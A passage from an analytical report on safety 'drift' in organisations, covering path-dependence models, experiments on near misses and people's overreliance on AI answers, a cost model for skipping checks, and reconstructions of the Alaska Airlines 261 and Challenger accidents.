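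Path dependence works almost the opposite way. The standard illustration is an urn devised by the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between none and all. The early draws largely determine where it settles. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds, whereas the thousandth draw can change the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. After watching enough early draws, an observer can predict the final share quite well.

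The economist W. Brian Arthur used a similar idea to explain how one of two competing technologies can take over a market. Buyers arrive in random order, and half of them naturally prefer technology A while the rest prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people use it. A buyer who prefers B gets a benefit of b + s·n_B from it and a + s·n_A from A, where b is greater than a, n_A and n_B are the numbers of existing users, and s is the value that each user adds. This buyer will nevertheless choose A once

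n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s

From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. If buyers on each side value their preferred technology as much as nine and a half extra users, a lead of ten is enough to make everyone choose the leader, and chance produces such a lead after 100 buyers on average. The winner need not be the better technology. Finding out whether companies have become tied to particular AI systems in this way would require adoption histories.

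The drift account requires path dependence, because each accepted step becomes the starting point for the next. Sensitive dependence would undermine the theory, because it would send similar organizations in different directions, while drift theorists expect organizations under similar pressure to move the same way. It would also make prevention almost hopeless, since the early differences that mattered would be too small to detect. With path dependence, a manager can see the early choices and reverse them while that is still easy.

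The direction of drift still has to come from the pressure to save money and effort, because path dependence doesn't supply one. Pólya's urn, for example, is as likely to end up mostly blue as mostly red.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, applied these ideas to people who use an AI assistant at work. Each simulated person can do a task alone, accept the AI's answer or check it first. People who check learn how good the answer really was. Those who accept it unchecked get a weaker signal that errs on the favorable side, much like the feedback imbalance Dekker describes. They also notice what colleagues do, and seeing others skip the check makes skipping it more attractive. In a simplified version, the share of people who don't check, u, settles where

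u = σ(θ(su − c))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The strength of colleagues' influence is s, the advantage of being careful is c, and θ measures how consistently people choose the option that seems better to them. When θs is greater than 4 and c falls within a certain range, the equation has two stable solutions. For example, with θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, a workplace can settle with about 7 percent or about 93 percent of people not checking, depending on whether it starts below or above 50 percent.

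Early habits did not become fixed in this way in Biswas's full simulation of 400 people. Differences in their skill, trust and tasks smoothed out the sudden jump between the two states. Overreliance still rose substantially when people could see and copy colleagues who skipped the check, from about 0.30 to 0.51 on a scale that weights unchecked answers by how wrong they are. How people were connected made almost no difference under ordinary learning from experience. Making checks visible to colleagues as well, or weakening the influence of those who skipped them, reversed the effect. These results suggest that a company might gain more from showing staff that their colleagues check than from worrying about a point of no return.

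### Drifting practice and drifting standards

A margin can shrink because people work closer to a limit or because someone lowers the limit. It can also appear to grow because someone has raised the limit. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, separates these possibilities with an identity:

Δm = Δρ − Δr

The margin m is the declared limit ρ minus the measured state r, so the change in the margin equals the change in the limit minus the change in the state. Krasnovsky's example is software that retries failed requests. A retry may rescue the request, but it also adds load, so engineers limit the share of attempts that may be retries. In recorded trials with injected faults, raising the number of permitted attempts from two to three allowed 667 requests to succeed on the third try, and each of these looked like a benefit even though it added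 work.

In two of the trials, the software made 100 first attempts and 20 retries, so retries were 16.7 percent of the total. With a limit of 50 percent, the margin was 33.3 percentage points in both. But the retry share had just fallen to 16.7 percent in one trial and had just risen to it in the other, which a single reading would not show. When Krasnovsky reassessed one of these trials with a limit of 20 percent, the margin dropped to 3.3 points, although the software's behavior was the same.

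Drift theorists worry more about the reverse. Suppose retries rise from 17 to 25 percent while managers relax the limit from 20 to 30. The limit has risen by 10 points and retries by 8, so the margin on paper grows by 2. An inspector who looked only at compliance would record an improvement, and would have to track retries and the limit separately to see that practice was moving toward overload and the standard was moving ahead of it, which is how Wynne said rules change.

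Keeping such a record is harder when the components change. Krasnovsky's trials included components that engineers split, replaced or merged. A monitor that kept its original list of components gave a reading in only 129 of 362 assessments, and in 48 of those it was wrong about whether the software was within its limit. Monitors with an up-to-date list gave 304 readings, all correct. But they depended on engineers labeling every change, and a company that rents an AI model may not know when the supplier has altered it.

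A more basic difficulty is that ρ is whatever limit people have declared. Krasnovsky has not yet shown how the retry limits relate to actual service failures. If a supplier's new AI model brought the point of real failure closer, the declared margin could stay the same while the organization became less safe.

### Sufficient mechanisms and actual firms

A simulation can show that a proposed mechanism is sufficient, meaning that the stated assumptions produce the pattern. This is useful because verbal theories often rely on steps that don't follow. Biswas claims only this for the AI model, which is meant to identify mechanisms and the direction of their effects, not to forecast what a particular workplace will do.

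The simulation that accompanies *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap* shows how much a model's results depend on its assumptions. In the simulation, as common failures become rarer, a regulator comes to trust the company it oversees and lets it reduce the safeguards that stop an incident from becoming a disaster. Standards are revised less often because few failures prompt a revision, and the company gradually gives up safety for productivity. In the main run, an insider goes public after 52 months, too late to prevent a disaster at about 63 months.

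The modelers chose values for the 43 parameters so that the run would resemble the history of the Alaska Airlines crash. They then raised and lowered each of the twelve most influential parameters by 10 percent, and the disaster still happened in all 24 variants. This result is less robust than it sounds, because the equations always produce a disaster when its likelihood exceeds the capacity to prevent it, and chance plays no part. Larger changes, such as cutting the normal level of cooperation between regulator and company from 0.5 to 0.3 or doubling the effect of technical safety standards, did avert the disaster for the ten years simulated. By the end of the run with doubled standards, however, prevention capacity had fallen to 0.45 and the likelihood of disaster had reached 0.43, so a slightly longer simulation might well have ended in disaster.

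The models also differ in mechanism. Morrison and Wears obtain drift from reinforcing loops that move the limits, while the confidence-trap simulation has five loops, all classified in the paper as balancing. Both produce a long decline in safety. A researcher who found such a decline in a real company could not tell from its shape which account was right, or whether either was. A company that had tested its equipment, found the old standard needlessly strict and relaxed it in stages might produce the same curve for years.

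To show that drift operates in a given firm, a researcher would have to measure what the modelers assumed. These assumptions include how far managers lower a limit after it is crossed without harm, how much staff cut back on checks after a run of good results, and whether anyone had evidence about the remaining margin when the limit moved.

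## Controlled experiments on gradual change, near misses and reliance

Experimenters can test some of the modelers' assumptions one at a time. They randomly assign people to groups, give every group the same decision, and vary only what came before it or what is at stake. The experiments cover three parts of the theory (small steps, clean outcomes and early influence) and people's willingness to accept an AI model's answer without checking it.

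### Small steps

The best-known experiment on small steps is no longer reliable evidence. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked whether people accept misconduct more readily when it grows gradually. In the first study, 76 participants, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar that always held about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected estimates of the amount. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14, while the other saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent.

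Participants earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved. Each approved estimate had a one-in-ten chance of being checked automatically, and participants were fined $5 if the check found it was too far out. In both groups, approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents. Over the last six rounds, the gradual group approved 52 percent of the inflated estimates and the other group approved 24 percent.

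Three more studies, with 74, 148 and 65 participants, found similar gaps. In one, participants made their own estimates after seeing the inflated ones. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the other group $10.23, as if the gradual group's idea of a normal jar had shifted. In the last study, participants earned money only for correct judgments, and approval rates were 19 percent in the gradual group and 3 percent in the other.

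Max Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on their joint work, that a direct replication he took part in, of a representative study, did not confirm the original results. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of research fraud, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). The blog Data Colada, which raised the concerns, had focused on four later papers. Gino denies any misconduct, according to Byrne's *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). The failed replication is reason enough to set the 2009 figures aside.

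Big Think describes a separate experiment on people's own cheating. Half the participants cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round, and 60 percent cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last. Only about 30 percent of people who had no chance to cheat in the first two rounds cheated in the last. People's standards may have slipped during the early rounds, but they may also have learned that nobody would catch them.

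Both experiments concern dishonesty, whereas Dekker's theory is about steps that people think are proper. An engineer who approves a slightly longer maintenance interval isn't signing a false statement. So for steps like this, the claim that people accept gradually what they would refuse all at once has little experimental support and rests mainly on case histories.

### Near misses

The evidence is better for near misses, events that could well have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager much the same after a near miss as after a success, and only failure made a significant difference to the ratings.

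In a second set of studies, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day how much risk to take with its wheels. Everyone received the same failure data. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same briefing, except that one group's version ended with a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

They did so because they felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. Managers could therefore understand that a clean record proves little and still become less cautious.

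*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) extended the work to natural hazards. Both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. Much of this research comes from one team, but other researchers have found something similar in gambling. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* reports experiments with 51 and 104 people, in which participants felt luckier when a wheel of fortune stopped close to a major penalty, even though they had neither won nor lost anything.

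A near miss can also make people more careful. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by the same team. That paper found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and become more cautious when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The studies of farmers reviewed in *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* are also mixed. In some, a near miss made farmers more averse to risk, and in others it gave them a stronger sense of control. Some evidence also suggests that the added caution fades.

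Much therefore depends on how an organization describes a near miss. Suppose an AI model drafts a report for a client, and a reviewer finds an invented figure in it an hour before it goes out. The manager could conclude that the review process works, or could equally conclude that the client nearly received a false figure and ask how many others got through.

### Early influence

In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment that shows path dependence unusually clearly, because it repeated the same process several times from the same starting point. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each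 song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads.

The worlds produced different hits. One song that came 26th among visitors who chose independently was first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers strengthened the social influence by listing songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

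Salganik and Watts later tested whether false popularity would last. They inverted the songs' popularity ranking partway through the experiment and let new visitors continue from the inverted ranking. The false popularity became real for most songs, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

Visitors could judge a song by listening to it, which probably helped the best ones recover. The songs were also free, so visitors lost nothing by changing their minds. A firm that picks an AI model because its competitors use it may find the model's weaknesses much harder to see, so a poor early choice could last longer.

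### Accepting an AI model's answer

Psychologists who study overreliance count how often people accept an AI model's answer when it is wrong. Early experiments often found that showing people an explanation of the answer did not reduce overreliance. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

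The experiments varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the bonus for a right answer, and all three affected overreliance. An explanation helped when it made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided, but did little when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. Larger bonuses also made people more careful. Overreliance in these experiments seems to reflect people's decisions about where to spend effort more than blind faith in machines.

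Later experiments with chatbots suggest that this is only a partial explanation. In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying for each correct answer and giving immediate feedback improved scores, but a faulty chatbot still lowered them. If people were only weighing costs and benefits, one would expect the payment to have had a larger effect.

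Professional training does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to each of 44 physicians who had taken a course in using AI. Half could consult ChatGPT recommendations with no planted errors, and the other half could consult recommendations that were deliberately wrong in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85 percent in the first group and 73 percent in the second.

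The experimenters in both studies planted the errors, so the results show what people do when an AI model is wrong but provide little evidence of how often it is wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, which lowers the expected benefit of each check and gives people a better reason to skip it. As a result, people may be less likely to catch each remaining mistake.

### Minutes, individuals and missing institutions

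Drift takes months or years, but most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. A single session cannot show whether a participant who becomes less careful after one near miss would become careful again within a week or relax further with each success. Similarly, the physicians' trial compares two groups at one moment, so it does not show whether the same doctors would check less after a year of good advice.

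Participants also mostly decided alone. In an organization, colleagues may catch a mistake, and a manager can keep records or require a second signature. But people may also check less because they expect a colleague to do it. No participant answered to a regulator, who might have slowed the loss of caution or approved it, and none had to match a competitor that had cut its reviewers. The experiments cannot show whether these influences would cancel out.

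In the bonus experiments, participants who made a mistake lost their own money. At work, much of the loss from a mistake falls on customers, patients or another department, which changes the decision considerably.

### When it pays to skip a check

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI model to decide small claims. Checking a decision takes an employee six minutes and costs the claims department $5. These checks catch 90 percent of errors. Each uncaught error costs $400, of which the department bears $100 in complaints and rework and the customer bears $300.

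If c is the cost of a check, e the error rate, d the share of errors that a check catches, L the total loss from an error and s the department's share of that loss, checking pays for the department when

d · e · s · L > c

It is worthwhile for the group as a whole when d · e · L > c. The two conditions differ only in s, which is one quarter here.

| Error rate | Value of a check to the department | Value to everyone | Department's cheapest choice | Best choice overall |
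|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.90 | $3.60 | Skip | Skip |
| 2% | $1.80 | $7.20 | Skip | Check |
| 4% | $3.60 | $14.40 | Skip | Check |
| 6% | $5.40 | $21.60 | Check | Check |

At an error rate of 2 percent, a department that handles 10,000 claims a year saves $50,000 by not checking them and loses $18,000 through errors that checks would have caught. Its accounts show a $32,000 improvement, but its customers lose $54,000, so the company and its customers together are $22,000 worse off. Nobody in the department has misunderstood the risk or broken a rule.

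At an error rate of 1 percent, skipping the check is the right decision for everyone, so a department that skips it on good evidence that the rate is that low is not drifting. Between about 1.4 and 5.6 percent, skipping the check benefits the department but is worse overall. The company could align the two interests by charging the department the full $400 for each error.

Even if the department bore the whole loss, a difficulty would remain when two people review the same claim. Suppose the second reviewer will independently catch 90 percent of the errors that remain after the first review. At an error rate of 2 percent, the first reviewer's check is worth only 72 cents, because it matters only when the second reviewer would have missed the error. Skipping it makes sense as long as the second reviewer does check, but if the second reviewer reasons the same way about the first, nobody checks.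 Rasmussen had much the same worry about plants with several independent defenses.

Skipping checks also removes the information needed to reconsider the decision. If the supplier replaces the model and the error rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent, skipping is still cheapest for the department, but the net loss to the company and its customers rises from $2.20 to $9.40 a claim. The department may not find out, because some customers who wrongly lose a claim will never complain.

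Checking a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 claims would restore some of this information for only $2,500 a year. It would find about nine errors at the old rate or 18 at the new one, usually enough to suggest that something had changed. But with a new model every month, the sample would cover only about 42 claims per version and find an average of 0.75 errors at the old rate or 1.5 at the new one, too few to tell the two rates apart.

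## Accident reconstructions: Alaska Airlines 261 and Challenger

The case for drift over years rests largely on reconstructions of accidents. Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, to San Francisco. On 31 January 2000, it dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for almost three years. Its report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), has enough detail on maintenance for readers to check Dekker's interpretation step by step.

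The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail that keeps an airplane level. On an MD-83, a motor tilts it by turning a long screw (the jackscrew) inside a bronze nut. The nut is softer than the screw, so its threads wear first, and grease slows the wear. On flight 261, about 90 percent of the nut's thread thickness had worn away before the rest sheared off. The stabilizer jammed soon after takeoff, and the crew flew on for more than two hours before the screw pulled out of the nut.

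### How the intervals grew

To protect the nut, mechanics greased the jackscrew at set intervals and, less often, measured the play between screw and nut to see how far the threads had worn. In 1964 Douglas, which designed the MD-83's predecessor, the DC-9, specified greasing every 300 to 350 flight hours. It later recommended every 600 to 900 hours in its maintenance plans for airlines. The NTSB traced Alaska Airlines' own intervals from 1985 on, along with what it could learn about their approval by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

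| Date | Greasing interval (flight hours) | Wear-check interval (flight hours) | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 | FAA approved the airline's initial program |
| 1987 | 500 | No change recorded | Not stated |
| 1988 | 1,000 | About 6,400 (26 months) | Wear check needed FAA approval; no justification found for either change |
| 1991 | 1,200 | No change recorded | No justification found |
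| 1994 | 1,600 | No change recorded | No justification found |
| 1996 | About 2,550 (8 months) | About 9,550 (30 months) | FAA inspector accepted the greasing interval; FAA approved the wear-check interval |

Dekker's account makes the lengthening of the maintenance intervals look slightly steadier than it was. He dates the 1,000-hour greasing interval to 1987, when the airline had just shortened the interval to 500 hours. He also gives the initial wear-check interval as 2,500 hours, but that was the interval between major inspections, called C checks. The airline measured wear at every second C check, or every 5,000 hours, so the wear-check interval later nearly doubled rather than almost quadrupling, as Dekker's figures imply.

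Some of the steps were large. The airline's greasing interval doubled in 1988 and grew by more than half in 1996. The manufacturer made the largest increase, raising its recommended maximum from 900 hours to 3,600 in 1996, and the airline cited this figure to justify its own increase. A review board under an FAA chairman had moved the jackscrew into a large package of tasks and extended the interval for the whole package without analyzing each task. The board did not consider the earlier recommendation, and nobody consulted the design engineers, who did not know about the change. People seem to have accepted this fourfold increase because it was one line in a long list, whereas in Dekker's theory they accept a change because it is small.

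The wear-check interval grew in a way that fits the theory better. In 1988 the airline began to schedule C checks by the calendar, with no limit on flight hours. The wear-check interval then grew by 15 percent in calendar time, from 26 months to 30. But the airplanes were also flying nearly 30 percent more hours a month by 1996, so the interval grew by about half in flight hours, which determine how much the threads wear. Most of that growth came from busier flight schedules, and no maintenance planner had to propose it. The same thing could happen in a company that reviews an AI system every quarter while the system handles more and more decisions.

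The manufacturer recommended checking the nut for wear every 30 months or about 7,200 flight hours, whichever came first. Alaska was the only US carrier that used a calendar limit alone. If it had also followed the hour limit, mechanics would have measured the nut's wear 1,800 to 2,000 flight hours before the crash.

To support extending the interval between C checks in 1996, the airline reviewed the defects mechanics had reported on five of its roughly 40 MD-80s. The review led planners to keep shorter intervals for two other greasing jobs, on wing doors and elevator hinges. It found no comparable defects on the jackscrew, but a wear reading within limits would not have counted as a defect. The NTSB thought the airline and the FAA had treated this lack of history as sufficient reason to extend the check interval. This was again the error of treating a clean record as evidence of safety,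 made worse because the record left out the relevant wear measurements.

### Why the readings showed no trend

Mechanics had to replace the jackscrew assembly if the play exceeded 0.040 inch. Until July 2000, they did not have to record a reading below that limit. The accident airplane was checked for wear only three times, at about 2,700, 9,200 and 17,700 flight hours, so even complete records would have contained only three measurements.

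The readings were also unreliable. Engineers expected a nut to wear by about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours, or 0.0085 inch between the airplane's second and third checks. In 1997, two checks of the same nut three days apart differed by 0.007 inch. The airline owned a single fixture for the test, and the NTSB concluded that the airline had made it in-house without following the manufacturer's specifications. In the NTSB's trials, similar homemade fixtures sometimes gave readings up to 0.005 inch lower than the manufacturer's fixture did.

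The manufacturer had shown interest in the numbers, contrary to what Dekker writes. After one airline reported a nut that had worn out early, the company, by then McDonnell Douglas, asked operators in 1990 for their average wear rates. Eleven MD-80 operators replied, and their overall average was 0.0013 inch per 1,000 hours. Such an average can easily hide one badly worn nut. In a 1991 letter, the company reported the results and repeated its advice to grease every 600 hours. Alaska's maintenance department received the letter, but its own interval was by then 1,200 hours.

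The last check came close to preventing the accident. On 27 September 1997, at the airline's base in Oakland, a mechanic and an inspector measured exactly 0.040 inch. They wrote a work card calling for a replacement, and a supervisor signed it. The part was not in stock, and the engineering order on the card was for a different airplane model. Three days later, a lead mechanic on the night shift crossed out the replacement because 0.040 was within the limit, and ordered a new check. The new check gave 0.033 inch five times in a row, and the airplane went back into service.

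The lead mechanic was right about the rule, but the inspector who had wanted the nut replaced had asked a better question, which was how much more it could wear in the two years or more before its next check. At the normal rate, a nut with 0.033 inch of play would reach about 0.043 inch after another 9,550 hours, so it would exceed the limit before that check even if nothing went wrong. When Douglas set the limit in 1967, it recommended checks every 3,600 hours, and a nut would normally wear by less than 0.004 inch between them. The limit stayed at 0.040 inch for three decades, while the longer interval used up the margin it had allowed for further wear. That alone would not have brought down the airplane, because a nut could carry normal flight loads with about twice that much play. But over its last 28 months, this nut wore on average more than ten times as fast as expected.

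The NTSB later recommended that airlines record every reading by serial number and calculate each part's wear rate. This works only if the part stays in service for years, and a rented AI model may not.

### Did anyone break a rule?

After listing the wear-check extensions, Dekker writes, "No rules were violated, no laws broken." This is mostly true of the intervals themselves. The manufacturer's figures were recommendations, and the FAA accepted or approved both 1996 changes. Nobody can judge the reasoning behind the three earlier increases in the greasing interval, because the NTSB could not determine what justification, if any, the airline had offered.

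The claim does not accurately describe how the airline worked. Investigators found no usable grease on the working part of the screw, and the passage that should have held fresh grease contained a dry, claylike residue. They concluded that mechanics had skipped or poorly done at least the last greasing, in September 1999, and probably earlier ones. The mechanic responsible said the job took about an hour, but Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, estimated four and a half person-hours.

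The airline had also switched to a new grease without several signatures and an internal approval that its own procedures required, although tests later found that the grease had not contributed to the wear. After the crash, FAA inspectors found that the post of director of maintenance, which regulations require an airline to fill, had been vacant for nearly two years while two people shared the work. They also found that the maintenance manual did not match what mechanics did, and that two airplanes had left C checks with incomplete paperwork.

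Dekker reports the poor greasing and explains it well. Mechanics in San Francisco often did the job outdoors at night, from the basket of a lift truck, sometimes in the rain. They reached the jackscrew through two small openings, and a hand in the opening blocked the view. No inspector had to check the result. These conditions make the mechanic's conduct understandable, but it still did not comply with the procedure. Snook's practical drift, in which daily work moves away from written procedure, describes the airline better than a theory in which everyone follows the rules.

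The people involved drew different conclusions from the same facts. NTSB member John Goglia called the crash "a maintenance accident", according to Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *From C-Check to Tragedy*. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* attributed the crash to long operation without adequate grease, combined with the airline's extended wear-check interval. Boeing had an interest in the answer because the board was also examining its design and greasing recommendation. The NTSB named insufficient lubrication by the airline as the cause. It listed the longer intervals, the FAA's approval of them and the lack of a backup for the nut's threads as contributing factors.

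The missing backup is hard to explain by drift alone, because the weakness dated from the 1960s, before any maintenance intervals were extended. The designers had given the screw and nut two sets of threads and assumed that one would always hold. But both sets carried the load and wore down together, and neither the manufacturer nor the FAA had considered wear as a way the system could fail.

### Challenger

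In Vaughan's reconstruction of the Challenger disaster, unlike in Dekker's case, the warning signs were on record at NASA. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the rockets' segments. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) summarize the history in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. Engineers had found erosion of the main O-rings on 14 of the previous 24 missions, including nine of the last ten. On some flights the backup ring was damaged too. NASA classed the seal as a part whose failure would probably destroy the vehicle, yet managers repeatedly waived the launch restriction that came with this classification.

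In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes a sequence that recurred over several years. Engineers found damage, formally recognized it as a risk, analyzed it and concluded that it was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. The original design allowed for no erosion. Once a certain amount had proved harmless, engineers came to expect that amount and investigated only erosion beyond it. One manager said afterward that the risk of erosion was "accepted and indeed expected" and so no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. Each new entry in the records helped to justify the next launch, so good record-keeping did not stop the drift.

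The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly. The forecast was for about −1°C, and they had no data showing that the seals would work below 12°C. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and then withdrew the objection.

This dispute complicates the idea that each step looks acceptable to the people who take it. Several of the engineers closest to the seals thought this one was unacceptable and said so. The step was also large, to a temperature 13 degrees below the range they had evidence for. The earlier small steps mattered because they had shifted the burden of proof. By then it was normal to fly with some erosion, so the engineers had to show that the cold made it dangerous, and by NASA's usual standards their case was weak. They had seen hot gas get past the seals on a warm launch as well as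 a cold one.

The presidential commission later showed that better evidence had been available. The engineers had compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that the type of joint that failed had been damaged on all four launches below about 18°C, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

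### Selection and hindsight

Research on drift has the same weakness as the engineers' comparison, as Perrow's criticism of accident reports implies. Writers return to a few disasters, such as Challenger, Columbia (where NASA had reclassified foam strikes) and, more recently, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They seldom study organizations that relaxed their standards just as far without harm.

The NTSB looked at other airplanes after Flight 261, which allows a partial comparison. Alaska's 34 MD-80s all had the same maintenance schedule, but only three are known to have had unusually fast wear. One other operator had an even longer interval between wear checks. Long intervals alone were therefore not enough to wear out a nut. The NTSB could explain the fast wear on the three airplanes only by a lack of grease, and laboratory tests showed that metal without grease wore about ten times as fast.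 Drift in this case mainly made the airline less able to tolerate ordinary bad work, because longer intervals increased the damage a single mistake could do. If a mechanic skips one greasing on a 500-hour schedule, the part goes 1,000 hours without fresh grease, but on Alaska's schedule it goes about 5,100.

Hindsight creates a second difficulty. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who knew how the war had ended rated that outcome as more likely than people who did not know. They could not fully ignore the outcome even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

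A table of jackscrew intervals has a similar effect, because it shows only one of the many tasks that planners were changing at the same time and leaves out the changes that did no harm. The warnings about Alaska Airlines also look clearer now than they would have then. In October 1998, a senior lead mechanic at Oakland told the FAA that people there had falsified maintenance records, which led to a three-year criminal investigation that ended without charges. In November 1999, eleven weeks before the crash, the head of the local FAA office warned that a shortage of inspectors was raising the risk of an accident at the airline. But in September 1998, Defense Department inspectors had praised the airline's "strong oversight of maintenance" and rated its program above their standards. Someone who read all three documents in December 1999 would have had reason to worry, but no reason to suspect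 a jackscrew in particular.

The mechanic's allegation and the FAA memorandum also count against Dekker's claim that accidents in very safe industries follow from normal work, with no reported trouble beforehand. People inside and outside the airline had warned of problems, though neither warning was an incident report in the usual sense.

Hopkins accepts that hindsight distorts judgments of blame, but argues that it is useful for prevention. To decide whether the lead mechanic at Oakland was at fault, an investigator should consider only what that person knew on 30 September 1997, when the reading was within the limit and the rules allowed the airplane to fly. To prevent another crash, the investigator can use everything learned since. The NTSB did this when it recommended that an inspector sign off each greasing and that airlines justify any longer interval with data for each task. Soon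 after the crash, the FAA had already cut the greasing interval to 650 hours and the wear-check interval to 2,000 hours. None of these measures depends on showing that anyone should have foreseen the accident.

Hopkins is right about this, and it greatly weakens Dekker's complaint that the NTSB found only faults and deficiencies. The board also reconstructed the history of the intervals, which is where Dekker got his account of the drift. But researchers can't use hindsight to correct for the way they choose their cases. They can learn what would have prevented one crash, but not how often drift of this kind leads to one.

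### The wider literature

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed how researchers have used Vaughan's concept in other high-risk industries. They searched four databases in February 2021 and found 147 papers, of which 33 met their criteria. Fourteen were about health care, and nine were about oil, chemicals, nuclear power and similar industries. The other ten covered rail, aviation, firefighting and food processing, or did not focus on a single industry.

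They grouped the papers' findings into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership, culture and the absence of bad consequences. They drew a diagram in which people grow used to a risk, depart from procedure, see no harm and repeat the departure. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 health care papers. Growing used to risk appeared in only three of the health care papers, compared with eight of the nine from the process and energy industries. Several papers suggested that a new safety device can encourage people to skip older precautions, much as Cook and Rasmussen feared for hospital computers.

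This agreement among sectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that used the term "normalization of deviance" or a close variant, and so mostly found authors who already thought the idea applied. A theme that appears in many papers may be popular without being a cause. About two thirds of the papers relied on secondary data, and many were purely conceptual. The reviewers did not formally assess the papers' quality, only one person coded them, and 20 papers were left out because the reviewers could not get the full text.

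One of the few quantitative findings that Sedlar and colleagues cite comes from Dillon, Tinsley and two co-workers, who counted the anomalies staff reported on shuttle missions. The number fell over time before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters. The researchers thought staff had stopped reporting familiar problems, but successful repairs would also have lowered the count. Sedlar and colleagues describe their diagram as preliminary and untested, and call for researchers to observe working life directly and run experiments in which workers respond to invented scenarios.

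## Field measurements of practice moving away from rules

Researchers have rarely observed working life as Sedlar and colleagues recommend. Only three of the 33 papers in their review list observation of people at work among their methods. Stronger evidence on drift comes from researchers who counted how often people followed a rule over months or years, without choosing sites because an accident had happened there.

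### A new rule on an anesthesia ward

In 2004 the chief anesthetist at Percy, a French military teaching hospital, introduced a rule requiring anesthetists to write in the patient's file, the day before an operation, which drugs they would use and how they would keep the airway open. The doctor who visited the patient was not always the one who gave the anesthetic, so a written plan might prevent mistakes.

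*The natural lifespan of a safety policy* (de Saint Maurice, Auroy and Vincent, 2010) compared 717 patient files from four periods to see how long staff followed a rule about what to record. The researchers' colleagues did not know about the study, and nobody issued reminders. Staff recorded an average of 62 percent of the required items before the rule and 78 percent in the first two weeks after it. Six months later, the average had fallen by no more than chance could explain. By twelve months it had dropped sharply, and entries for the drugs that start the anesthetic were almost back to their old level.

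The ward faced the pressures Rasmussen described. On Sundays a single anesthetist had to see everyone on Monday's list and also handle emergencies. By the end of the year, plans for Monday's patients were less complete than those for other days. Once, an anesthetist refused to come back on a Sunday for a non-critical patient who had arrived late, and the discussion that followed convinced the staff that the rule was not absolutely necessary. The researchers also suspected that others became less strict when a senior colleague stopped complying, but they tracked only four doctors individually, too few to test this.

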